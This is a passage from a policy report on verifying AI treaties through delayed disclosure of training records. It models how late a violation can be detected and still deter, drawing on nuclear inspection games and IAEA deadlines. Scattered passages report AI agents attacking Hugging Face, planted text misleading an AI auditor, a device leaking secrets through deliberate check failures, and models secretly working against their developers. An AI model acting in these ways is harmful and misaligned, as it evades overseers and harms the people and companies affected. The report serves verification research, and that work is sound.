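Under Cankaya's rules, a party that can't produce a record matching its hash fails the check. Without this rule, a cheat could delete the evidence. But honest parties can also lose records when drives fail or someone erases the wrong files. If an honest party loses one record in 10,000 before disclosure, a verifier who asks for 3,000 records has a 26% chance of requesting at least one that was lost. Keeping spare copies reduces this risk, but it also gives thieves more places to steal the records from.

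Even if a record survives, the verifier may be unable to reproduce the computation from it. To repeat a computation exactly, the verifier needs to know which chips ran it, how the work was divided among them, which software versions they ran and how many requests they handled at once. Cankaya argues that with this information other hardware can imitate the original chips, and has demonstrated this on a small language model. For training, Choi and colleagues say the verifier needs hardware that can at least approximately reproduce the original run. After a long wait, the developer may have replaced its chips, and the engineers who remember an undocumented change may have left. An agreement that delays disclosure by several years might have to require developers to keep some of their old machines.

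The sampling formula applies to false alarms too. If an honest record fails by accident once in 1,000 checks, an audit of 3,000 honest records has a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. Cankaya points out that a failed check doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that changed a number in memory. The agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every failure as a violation, but accepting every excuse would let a cheat blame the equipment. He wants the parties to test the system thoroughly beforehand to learn which errors are normal, and to agree on how to investigate failures.

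Baker and colleagues describe how a verifier could escalate such an investigation. It could first ask for an explanation, perhaps through a permanent joint commission like those in some arms-control treaties. It could then check more records from the suspicious data centre, allow the tests to output more information, and finally ask to read the developer's code. In an extreme case, it could demand that the developer switch off its chips until the matter is settled. Switching off the chips only makes sense while the violation might still be going on, so after a year's wait it may be far too late to do so.

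### What a sealed check leaves for disclosure to do

If sealed checks worked, the developer could submit last week's training run instead of last year's, because a check that reveals only pass or fail puts new secrets at little more risk than old ones. The verifier would then find any violation much sooner.

Sealed checks would still leak a little information. Cankaya notes that a malicious device in the sealed room could fail on purpose to signal one bit. One such signal a day for three years would be enough to send about 137 characters. Toner observed that an algorithmic secret sometimes fits into one sentence, so the parties would have to limit how many unexplained failures they tolerate.

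Disclosure can't easily replace the sealed room either. Suppose a developer publishes its training recipe after 12 months. To confirm that the developer used that recipe, a verifier has to rerun segments of the training and compare the results with the checkpoints. But the checkpoints are weights, which delayed disclosure leaves out. The only other way is to repeat the whole run, which is enormously expensive, and small differences in rounding would still lead to a somewhat different model. Without a sealed check, a rival that reads the disclosed recipe largely has to trust that the developer used it.

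Disclosure would let people search the records for dangers that no test covers. An AI model could do some of this searching in a sealed room. Cankaya cites a scheme in which a model examines private files and returns only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Such a model might detect a danger but could not explain it, and text planted in the files could mislead it. A human expert with the training records could follow a suspicion from one document to the next and describe any danger to others.

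Disclosure could also help an honest developer clear itself of suspicion. According to Baker and colleagues, even a few kilobytes of output from a test might reveal an algorithm, so a developer will resist sharing anything beyond a pass or fail result. It should resist less as the disputed records age. After an unexplained failure, a developer might let the verifier's experts read a training recipe it abandoned a year ago, even if it would rather remain under suspicion than show them its current one.

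## How late a violation can be found and still be deterred

An audit might use surviving records to show that a training run broke the rules a year earlier. The prospect of that finding could have deterred the violator only if it expected to lose more from the eventual penalty than it would gain before then.

### A cheat who fears detection

The simplest model of such a violator comes from cryptography. Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, study parties who want to compute something together without showing each other their data. Cryptographers had mostly assumed either that everyone follows the procedure, which is too trusting for many purposes, or that some parties will cheat whatever the consequences, which makes protection slow and computationally demanding. Aumann and Lindell add the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but not to suffer the embarrassment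 and bad press of being caught. They think this describes many companies and governments better than either older assumption.

The method guarantees that the honest parties will catch any attempt to cheat with at least a certain probability, called the deterrence factor. In the basic version, one party prepares two copies of an encrypted program and the other opens and inspects one at random, which gives a deterrence factor of 50%. Preparing ten copies raises it to 90%. The percentage applies to attempts at cheating, not to all dealings between the parties, because a party that rarely cheats can only rarely be caught.

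Cankaya applies the idea to AI agreements. In his version, cheating isn't worthwhile if the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the expected gain. If the penalty is 20 units and the verifier catches 80% of violations, the expected penalty is 16 units, so a violation that gains 10 isn't worth the risk. He adds that a covert violator has to stay hidden every time, while an open attacker can keep trying. But a violator could test its tricks on a private replica of the verification system and use only those that worked.

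In Aumann and Lindell's procedures, the honest parties discover the cheating during the computation. Under delayed disclosure, the violator benefits from its violation for months before anyone looks, so the gain in Cankaya's inequality depends on how long disclosure is delayed.

### Adding time to the calculation

Let p be the probability of detection, L the penalty, and G(T) everything the violator gains in the T months before the penalty takes effect. The violation doesn't pay if:

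p × L > G(T)

The inputs below are illustrative. One unit is the violator's gain in the first month, and the penalty is again 20 units. If the gain stays at one unit a month, then G(T) = T. With an 80% chance of detection, the expected penalty is 16 units. The violator gains that much in 16 months, so a penalty that takes effect later doesn't deter.

If the rate of gain doubles every four months, the total is:

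G(T) = (4 / ln 2) × (2^(T/4) − 1)

The violator then has 5.8 units after four months and 17.3 after eight, and it passes 16 units after about 7.7 months.

| Probability of detection | Expected penalty | Limit if the gain is constant | Limit if the gain doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 units | 18 months | 8.2 months |
| 80% | 16 units | 16 months | 7.7 months |
| 40% | 8 units | 8 months | 5 months |
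| 20% | 4 units | 4 months | 3 months |

The disclosure lag can't take up all of this time, because the verifier also has to study the records and governments have to respond. Those two steps took two and three months in the timeline at the start of the report. Allowing five months for them leaves a lag of at most 11 months at 80% detection if the gain is constant, and 2.7 months if it doubles. At 40% detection, three months remain if the gain is constant and almost none if it doubles. The 12-month lag in that timeline put the response 17 months after the run ended, which would deter only in the most favourable case in the table, with 90% detection and a constant gain.

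A larger penalty extends the limit much less if the gain from a violation grows over time. With an 80% chance of detection, doubling the penalty to 40 units moves the limit from 16 months to 32 if the monthly gain is constant, but only from 7.7 months to 10.8 if it doubles every four months.

The calculation is also too favorable to the verifier, because it stops counting the gain at month T even for a violator who has escaped detection. If the violator's advantage lasts for 12 months and the doubling continues throughout, a violator who escapes gains about 40 units. With 80% detection, counting this gain shortens the limit from 7.7 months to 5.8. With 40% detection, even an immediate penalty wouldn't deter, because a 60% chance of 40 units is an expected gain of 24 units, and the expected penalty is only 8.

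### Why four months

The four-month doubling comes from measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) measures task length by the time a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which a model has a 50% success rate. In METR's data, this horizon has doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, 2026) reports a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter horizon, which requires an 80% success rate. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) also gives a doubling time of roughly four months. The trend since the spring is hard to read because the best models have reached 16 hours, and METR considers measurements above that level unreliable with its current tasks.

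The limit depends only modestly on the exact doubling time. With 80% detection, the limit would be 6.7 months for a doubling time of three months and 9.6 months for a doubling time of seven.

A bigger doubt is whether a violator's gain grows at the same rate as the horizon. A model that can handle tasks twice as long isn't necessarily worth twice as much. And if everyone's models are improving equally fast, a violator's advantage over its rivals might not grow at all. The doubling assumption is most plausible for an agreement that holds the other parties back, such as a pause or a strict cap, because the violator gets all the progress the others give up. Doubling could even be too slow an estimate if AI systems speed up AI research. For a rule that only requires paperwork before release, a constant gain is probably closer to the truth.

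### What nuclear inspectors learned from game theory

Game theorists have worked on a similar problem since the 1960s, mostly for arms control. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, analyse an operator who gains d for every unit of time that a violation stays hidden and loses b when inspectors find it. The operator will keep to the rules if the expected time to detection is less than b/d. If the loss is 20 units and the gain is one unit a month, the limit is 20 months, the same as the calculation above would give if detection were certain. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, similarly assume that the inspector's loss grows in proportion to the time between violation and detection.

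One of Avenhaus and Krieger's examples is a European store for used reactor fuel. Inspectors take a full inventory at the end of each year, which they assume will reveal any theft, and may also visit at the end of each of the first three quarters. With no visits, an operator who steals fuel in January has 12 months before anyone notices. If the inspectors can make only one visit and always come in the middle of the year, the operator can count on six months, either by starting in January or by waiting until they have left. Inspectors do better by choosing the date at random. The best plan is to come after three months with probability 1/3, after six with probability 1/2 and after nine with probability 1/6. The expected detection time is then at most 5.5 months, whenever the operator starts. A second visit reduces it to four months.

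They also calculate how many seals inspectors must check to keep the expected detection time at six months in a store with 100 sealed casks. Inspectors who come once must check 84 seals, while those who come twice must check 50 each time and those who come three times must check 46 each time. Before counting travel costs, the single visit takes the least work in total. An AI verifier with few auditors might likewise do better with one careful audit on an unpredictable date than with several superficial ones.

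However, surprise audits can't shorten the disclosure lag. If the verifier can't examine a record until it is 12 months old, a developer that breaks the rules today knows it is safe from the audit for a year. In the fuel store example, by contrast, the inspectors could come at the end of the next quarter.

In other versions of the game, such as the sequential game in *Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005), the players adjust their plans as the year goes on. Avenhaus and Krieger show that if inspections sometimes miss a violation, an operator who can see when they have taken place and adapt may gain extra time. AI developers would usually be able to do this, because they would have to supply the records for every audit.

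According to *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001), an inspected party is deterred only if it expects to gain less from illegal behaviour than from legal behaviour. Avenhaus and Krieger admit that in many applications one can estimate the gains and losses only very roughly or not at all. The gains and losses also differ from state to state. When officials at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tried to use a single standard of detection for states with different incentives, the statistician Carl Bennett complained that they were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem". A country that is slightly behind in AI and one that is hopelessly behind would have very different reasons to break the same rule, so a detection delay short enough to deter one might not deter the other.

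### Nuclear deadlines

Avenhaus and Krieger call the approach just described "playing for time", because the violator gains from every extra month of concealment. They contrast it with "critical time", in which the inspectors succeed only if they find the violation before a deadline. The idea of critical time comes from the IAEA, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons.

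The deadline depends on how long a country would need to turn the diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb, which the IAEA calls the conversion time. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* sets these goals:

| Diverted material | Conversion time | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in pure compounds, such as oxides | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
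| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium, or thorium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times assume the worst case, in which the country has already built the secret factories it needs, practised with harmless substitutes, and made and tested all the other parts of the bomb. The times exclude transporting the material and assembling the weapon. The IAEA's detection goals apply to an amount large enough for one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, and determine how often inspectors visit. These goals match the conversion times only approximately. For example, a well-prepared country that diverted plutonium metal could finish the plutonium parts in ten days and still have almost three weeks before the IAEA's deadline for detecting the diversion. The IAEA may accept longer detection times in countries where it has concluded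 that there is no undeclared material or activity.

These goals don't depend on the size of the penalty. The glossary's 2022 edition says the IAEA expects the risk of early detection to deter countries, but calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable". The agency therefore plans for detection times and probabilities, which it can calculate. Its sampling plans in 2001 aimed for a 90% chance of detection where it wanted a high probability and 20% where it accepted a low one. In the illustrative calculation above, with a 20% chance of detection, cheating becomes worthwhile after three or four months, which is less than the five months the verifier and governments need to act.

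The deadlines are also useless for material that inspectors don't know about. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, because the early IAEA system concentrated on declared sites. The same report points out that slow or unreliable verification gives even countries that would rather comply a reason to cheat first, if they can't be sure of catching a cheat in time.

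### A conversion time for AI

For AI, the equivalent of the conversion time would be the breakout time, the time a violator needs to gain an advantage that others can no longer reverse. Using the IAEA's method, the verifier would assume that the violator has already made every preparation it can, including installing the chips, testing the code on small models, and having people ready to use the result. The deadline for detection would depend on how much work remains, as it does for uranium and plutonium.

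A developer with the finished weights of a dangerous model is like a country with plutonium metal, because it could copy and run the weights within hours or days. One with a capable model that lacks only the final stages of training might need weeks. One with chips, data and code but no model would need perhaps three months for the main run and some weeks after that. A developer still building its data centre might be a year or more away. These are rough judgements, but they suggest that a 12-month lag suits only the last case. For a run that takes three months, a verifier using the IAEA's approach would want to find the violation by about the time the training ends.

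The deadline for detecting a violation is less clear for an AI model than for a bomb. A finished model isn't yet an irreversible advantage, and the violator may need more time to use it. OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after finishing the main training run, though a government in a hurry would be unlikely to wait that long. But a developer can copy a model's weights as often as it likes, whereas a country needs another 8 kilograms of plutonium for each additional bomb.

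An AI deadline would also go out of date quickly. The IAEA's table of conversion times is the same in the 2022 glossary as in the 2001 one, because the chemistry hasn't changed. Better training methods and more chips would keep shortening an AI breakout time, so negotiators would have to revise the table every few months or build in a large margin at the start. The catch-up time in *Agreements Have a Clock* more than halves in two years, which gives an idea of how large that margin might have to be.

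AI may have no such point of no return. Daley considers both a world in which neither side expects a small lead to become permanent and one in which a large enough lead is decisive. In the first, a late finding still has some value, and the steady accumulation of gains is the better model. In the second, a finding after the deadline is useless, and the leading country would have little reason to join an agreement that gives its rivals a warning. Nobody knows which is right, so a cautious verifier would plan for the second.

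### After detection

In *After Detection – What?*, the American strategist Iklé (1961) complained that the debate about arms control concentrated on how to detect violations and neglected what would happen next. He argued that a potential violator fears a response from the other side that would outweigh the gains from the violation, rather than detection itself. An agreement therefore needs both inspectors who can find violations and governments that are able and willing to respond to them.

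Such a response may not come even when nobody disputes the facts. In March 1935 Germany announced that it was introducing conscription, which the Treaty of Versailles banned. Three months later, Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a much larger navy than the treaty allowed.

Delay makes a strong response less likely. After a year, the violator can say that it has retired the model and that the managers responsible have left. Companies in other countries may have come to rely on its products. A leader who ordered the violation may also have expected to leave office before the records opened, in which case even the threat of a severe penalty would have done little to deter him.

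By the time a violation is found, the violator may also be harder to punish. Suppose, in the earlier example with 80% detection, that the penalty halves for every 12 months of delay because the violation has strengthened the violator's economy or armed forces. The limit then falls from 16 months to about 9.3 if the gain is constant, and from 7.7 months to 6.2 if the gain doubles every four months. In the extreme case, the violator becomes so strong that exposure can no longer hurt it, and even a covert adversary in Aumann and Lindell's sense would then have no reason to hide.

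Daley wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and on graduated consequences, such as stricter inspections followed by the loss of access to each other's markets. Governments could then respond faster, because they wouldn't have to negotiate penalties after finding a breach. If this cut the response time from three months to one, the longest lag that still deters a violation in the 80% case with a doubling gain would rise from 2.7 months to 4.7.

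There are limits to how automatic a penalty can be. Cankaya cites the false certainty about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as an example of governments escalating on ambiguous evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through the verification system itself, to prevent abuse. Both concerns are reasonable, but addressing them takes time, and the violator's gain keeps growing until the parties agree.

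### Which violations a late finding can put right

A late finding deters more if the verifier can still take back what the violator gained. Olympic officials can take back much of what an athlete won by cheating, which makes late testing a real threat. Anti-doping authorities keep athletes' samples for up to ten years and retest them with better methods, and athletes from the 2008 and 2012 Games lost medals years later.

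If a remedy recovers a share r of the gain from a violator who is caught, the expected gain falls to (1 − p × r) × G(T). With 80% detection and a gain that doubles every four months, recovering half the gain extends the limit from 7.7 months to 10. Recovering 90% extends it to 13.8 months, which allows a lag of almost nine months.

Deleting a model is the most obvious remedy, and regulators have used it. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app company Everalbum to delete models it had developed using its customers' pictures. How much of the gain deletion recovers depends on which rule the developer broke and what it did with the model before the order. The deadlines in the table are rough judgements.

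| Violation | Possible remedy | What the remedy can't recover | When a response still helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped evaluation | Run the test on the saved model | Harm from a dangerous model already in use | A year or more if the model proves safe, otherwise before wide release |
| Breach of a compute cap | Deduct the excess from future allowances | A lead that has become decisive | About a year for a small excess, much less for a large one |
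| Banned data | Return to an earlier checkpoint and retrain | What the model has taught its users or other models | Before wide use |
| Unlicensed training run | Delete the weights | Hidden copies, know-how and work the model has done | Before the developer copies or uses the model |
| Secret deployment | Shut the model down | Everything it did while running | While it is running |

A skipped evaluation is the easiest violation to put right. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to test whether new frontier models make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, and to deal with any unacceptable risk before releasing them widely. If the developer has kept the weights, the verifier can have the missing test done a year later. If the model passes, it has probably done little harm of this kind, and the developer gained only an earlier release. A fine larger than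 the profit from those extra weeks should deter developers from skipping the test. If the model fails, the developer can withdraw it unless it has published the weights, which nobody can recall.

If a developer slightly exceeds a cap on computing power, the parties could respond by reducing the developer's later allowance. The European Union does something similar with fishing. When a member country catches too much, the excess is deducted from its future quotas. A developer that used 20% more than its allowance this year might get 30% less next year. But this works only if next year's computing power is worth about as much as this year's. If a large excess lets a developer reach a dangerous capability before anyone else, a smaller allowance later does not make up for that. And if a developer uses better methods to build an equally dangerous model under the cap, it has not violated the cap.

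Deleting a banned dataset doesn't remove what a model has learned from it. If the forbidden data first appeared two-thirds of the way through a run, the developer could go back to the last checkpoint kept for an audit before that point and repeat only the final third. This would be expensive but much cheaper than starting again. Retraining wouldn't correct any other models trained on the first one's answers, so the verifier would have to find those as well. For data that helps someone design a pathogen, one user who asked the right questions during the delay could make the remedy worthless.

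An unlicensed training run is harder to undo, because the verifier can't confirm that the developer has deleted every copy. Even a ten-terabyte checkpoint fits on a few ordinary drives. The developer would also still know which methods worked, which would make a second run cheaper. If the model sat unused on a known server, deleting it might still remove most of the developer's gain. But few developers would spend tens of millions on a forbidden model and then leave it unused for the year before an audit.

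Discovering a secret deployment after it has happened reverses almost none of its effects. A government that used a model to break into a rival's computers keeps the stolen files after shutting the model down, and an election result stands even if a covert AI campaign influenced it. Cankaya considers the hidden use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to defend against, because the model is legal and only the requests to it are illegal. A developer could also use a secret model for its own research. The verifier could then make the developer delete the model, but the developer would still know what the model had discovered.

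## Whether one lag can protect secrets and deter violations

A single disclosure lag has to satisfy both the decay model and the timed deterrence model. Suppose a training secret's expected value halves every 4.8 months. A relaxed developer, willing to open its records once half the value has gone, needs a lag of 4.8 months. A strict developer that waits until only 20% is left needs about 11 months (4.8 × log₂ 5).

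In the deterrence model, with 80% detection and a gain that doubles every four months, a penalty of 20 units deters a violation only if it takes effect within 7.7 months. If the verifier and the governments behind it need two months to study the records and respond, the lag can be at most about 5.7 months. The relaxed developer can accept that lag, but the strict developer can't, because its secrets would still have about 44% of their value when disclosed.

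Two months is optimistic. The earlier timeline allowed five months, which would leave a lag of at most 2.7 months, too short even for the relaxed developer. Reading alone can take longer than two months. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up the company's research and published its findings a week later. Anthropic had invited the team and was cooperating. If a treaty verifier also took 12 weeks to report and governments acted the same day, the longest workable lag would be about 4.9 months.

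Developers need a longer lag if some details never lose their value. If a fifth of the original value is permanent, no lag will satisfy the strict developer, and the relaxed developer has to wait 6.8 months instead of 4.8. A lag of 6.8 months is longer than the verifier can allow.

The conflict disappears when breaking a rule benefits the violator only slowly. If the violator gains the same amount every month, the penalty can come as late as month 16 and still deter. With a response that takes two months, the lag can be as long as 14 months, which both developers could accept. A single lag of about a year could therefore suit a rule about paperwork or testing, but would fail for a cap on the most powerful models.

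### When progress speeds up

Suppose AI progress doubles in speed. The relaxed developer's secrets now lose half their value in 2.4 months, so it needs a lag of only that long. The violator gains in one month what used to take two, so the penalty has to take effect within 3.8 months. But diplomats and lawyers may not get any faster. If they still need two months to impose the penalty after disclosure, the lag can be no longer than about 1.8 months, which is too short for the developer.

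For a speed-up of k, the relaxed developer needs a lag of 4.8/k months, and the verifier can allow at most 7.7/k − 2 months. These are equal when k is about 1.4, so a fairly modest acceleration rules out a single lag. At double speed, governments could make a single lag possible again by imposing a penalty within about six weeks of the records being opened.

This result assumes that the gain from the violation is twice as large from the first month. If the first month's gain stays at one unit but doubles every two months instead of every four, the limit is 5.4 months and the lag can be up to 3.4 months. That would be long enough for the relaxed developer, but still not for the strict one, which needs 5.6 months.

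An agreement that slows AI down can also make it impossible for one lag to both protect secrets and deter violations. Under a pause or a strict cap, law-abiding developers do less research, so old secrets stay useful longer, while a violator continues at the old speed. If compliant research ran at half speed, the relaxed developer would need a lag of 9.6 months, but the verifier could still allow only 5.7. The harm would be smaller during a pause because a law-abiding rival couldn't do much with the secrets, but it could save them until the pause ended.

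All figures in the table are in months.

| Assumptions | Relaxed developer needs | Strict developer needs | Longest lag that deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain doubles every 4 months, 2-month response | 4.8 | 11.1 | 5.7 |
| The same, with a 5-month response | 4.8 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| A fifth of the secrets' value is permanent, 2-month response | 6.8 | No lag is enough | 5.7 |
| Constant gain, 2-month response | 4.8 | 11.1 | 14 |
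| Everything twice as fast, 2-month response | 2.4 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| Compliant research at half speed, violator unaffected | 9.6 | 22.3 | 5.7 |

### Has automated research begun to speed things up?

AI systems now help improve AI systems, which could cause the acceleration in this calculation. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the speed-up was 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. It also concluded, with low confidence, that there was no major obstacle to further acceleration in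 the next 12 months.

The estimate is fragile. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the test results are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR also warned, according to Infobae, that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real improvement, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's staff guessed in informal polls that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

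In the calculation above, a speed-up of 1.4 would leave the relaxed developer with about a day to spare, and 1.9 would leave it with no acceptable lag. METR's evidence doesn't show which is closer to the truth. A negotiator also can't simply apply these multiples to the four-month doubling, because that measurement dates from 2026, when some of the acceleration had already happened. And training secrets may not lose their value twice as fast when a score rises twice as fast.

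Secrets may not lose their value any faster. If AI doubles the pace of research at the leading company but not at its rival, the leader's secrets stay useful to that rival for as long as before, but the leader gains from a violation faster. The relaxed developer would then still need a lag of 4.8 months, while the verifier could allow only 1.8.

AI could also help the rival catch up, since the rival can buy access to the leader's released models and use them in its own research. It can't do this with unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the speed-up METR described came from unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October 2026.

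The other hope is that AI will shorten the verifier's response, since software can read records faster than people can, but the evidence so far is discouraging. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers, two of them from METR, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents because there was so much to read. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers reported that these agents had much worse judgement than people, and one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, complained of overconfident or wrong answers that left out key details. A government would hesitate to impose sanctions on such evidence, and even with perfect software, ministers would still have to agree on a penalty.

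A long lag would also have hidden the acceleration. METR dated the faster growth from October 2025, so a verifier reading Anthropic's records in October 2026 under a 12-month lag would only just have reached the month it began. Outsiders who look only at released models have a similar problem. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post on METR's findings, thezvi accepts that released models alone could suggest one jump in ability followed by growth at the old rate. That reading is untenable once the unreleased models are included.

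### Quick verdicts, later details

If no single lag works, the parties could use several. In the most promising arrangement, a sealed check would give a pass or a fail as soon as a training run ended, and the developer would disclose the details much later. The early result would limit what a violator could gain, and the later disclosure would let human experts look for whatever the check had missed.

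How much the later reading deters a violation depends on how fast the violator's gain grows. Suppose that the details open after 12 months, that experts then catch half of the violations the sealed check missed, and that a penalty of 20 units comes two months after any finding. A violator who passes the sealed check keeps gaining until month 14. If the gain is constant, the sealed check needs to catch only 18% of violations to make cheating unprofitable, compared with 44% if nobody ever opened the details. If the gain doubles every four months, the sealed check needs to catch 74%, compared with 77% without the later reading. The later reading therefore barely deters the most dangerous violations, and the arrangement has to rely on its sealed check to deter them. No sealed check for training yet comes near catching 74% of violations by a determined state.

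Later reading also tests the sealed check. If experts found a violation in a run that had passed, they would learn how the cheater evaded the check, and the parties could improve it for the next run.

### A different lag for each kind of detail

An agreement could also set a short lag for details that age quickly and a long one for the rest. To enforce a cap on computing power, a verifier mainly needs to know how many chips a developer used, for how long and how intensively. The developer could report this within days. A rival would learn something about the developer's capacity but little about how it builds its models. The developer could disclose the architecture after six months and the training recipe after two years, but might never disclose its list of data sources.

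Setting a different lag for each kind of detail works when the details that prove a violation are not the ones the developer most wants to hide. Under a ban on certain training data, they are the same, and data is among the slowest details to lose its value. A longer lag for data would therefore hide what the verifier needs to see early. Developers would also have a reason to file awkward records under the category with the longest lag, so somebody would have to check how records are classified.

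### Opening records early

With any fixed lag, a party that cheats can count on a period of safety before its records are disclosed. The parties could remove that certainty by letting the verifier demand a particular run's records immediately if it had evidence from another source, such as a whistleblower's account or a power bill that didn't match the declared work. The proposal for warheads in escrow includes a challenge of this kind.

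A rival could abuse the power by claiming to suspect whichever run interested it most. The parties could limit each side to a few challenges a year, as New START limited inspections. They could also appoint a neutral panel to read the records first and pass on only what bears on the accusation. If the United States and China can't agree on a panel, the quota has to be the main safeguard, and each challenge may reveal an important secret of the accused.

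Opening runs at random is a poor substitute for evidence. Suppose the verifier opened 10% of runs immediately and the rest after 12 months. With a 4.8-month half-life, the average value that developers gave away would rise from 18% to 26%, which they might tolerate. But even if experts caught 80% of the violations in the records they opened, the expected penalty from early opening would be only 1.6 units, and a violator would gain more than that in the two months before the penalty was imposed.

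### Evaluators inside the companies

The parties could instead give current details to a verifier they trust and keep them from everyone else. American companies have begun to do this within the United States. In an essay of September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies and giving them continuing access to training, so they would see records with no lag. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same "employee-like access".

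In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving such access to a team from METR. It said it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, like compute or training information, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would therefore see the information, and the public would get their evidence and conclusions.

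The strongest reason to let evaluators in early is that some dangers appear before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also do harm while a company uses it internally, which may begin long before release. If testing at the end of training is too late to catch such dangers, so is reading the records a year afterward.

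OpenAI's programme is narrower than Altman's promise. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations, whose terms thezvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo sends six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR studies misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce has six weeks to examine the tests that OpenAI applies after the main training, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire analyses what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

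Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, points out that the company can withhold information from Apollo for technical reasons or to protect security or intellectual property. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although it may say that OpenAI refused. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on its approved list.

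These restrictions suggest that delayed disclosure could be useful even when the evaluator is friendly. A company will want to limit what any outsider sees of its current secrets. If OpenAI refuses Apollo a document in November 2026 to protect its intellectual property, an agreement could entitle Apollo to read it a year later. The refusal would then delay the assessment but wouldn't hide the document permanently.

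The same could apply to publication. METR has worked in two stages for some time. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it wrote a private report for each company and published a joint one containing only the non-public information that the companies had approved. In its later study of Anthropic, METR was free to state its conclusions, but the company removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence, but the public still has to take those findings largely on trust. If redactions lapsed after a year or two, other researchers could then check METR's reasoning.

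Anthropic might still refuse to open the same records to a Chinese inspector. METR is an American non-profit that doesn't build competing models, and Anthropic chose to invite it. The evaluators' experience is better evidence of how long an audit takes and how a nervous company restricts one than of what rival states would accept.

### Would the parties bargain for long lags?

A developer can always think of a reason to keep its records closed for longer, and its government may argue for this in negotiations. But in a treaty between two AI powers, each government inspects the other and is inspected itself. Every month it adds to the delay to protect its own laboratories also gives the other side's laboratories another month to cheat. That should discourage an honest government that fears its rival from seeking a long delay, but it won't discourage one that plans to cheat. A leader with many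 valuable methods may also care more about secrecy than a follower does.

The parties could attach stricter terms to a long lag. Under the assumptions above, a developer that wanted the strict developer's 11 months would have to accept a penalty of about 63 units instead of 20 for deterrence to hold. Few governments would agree to a penalty three times as large, and fewer could be relied on to impose it. A more practical term would be extra sealed checks for any run whose records stay closed past the normal date. The agreement could also tie the lag to a published measure of AI progress, so that it shortens automatically when progress speeds up. Otherwise a party that benefited from an outdated lag could block every attempt to change it.

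Starting with a long lag and shortening it later may be difficult under American law. Hattingh explains that the US constitution protects trade secrets as property, so a company forced to reveal them may be able to claim that the government has taken its property. That claim depends largely on whether the company had good reason to expect secrecy. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency couldn't publish pesticide data that Monsanto had submitted under a promise of confidentiality, but could publish data the company submitted after a new law had removed the promise. In 2002 an appeals court went further and protected the ingredients of Philip Morris's cigarettes without any explicit promise, because the law had traditionally allowed tobacco companies to keep them secret.

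A government that expects to need shorter lags should therefore say so before the first developer hands over a record. Hattingh mentions that a government could get around the problem by making disclosure a condition of some benefit, such as a registration, or by offering compensation. Both would work better for an AI agreement if the law included them from the start.

### Would published recipes help third parties?

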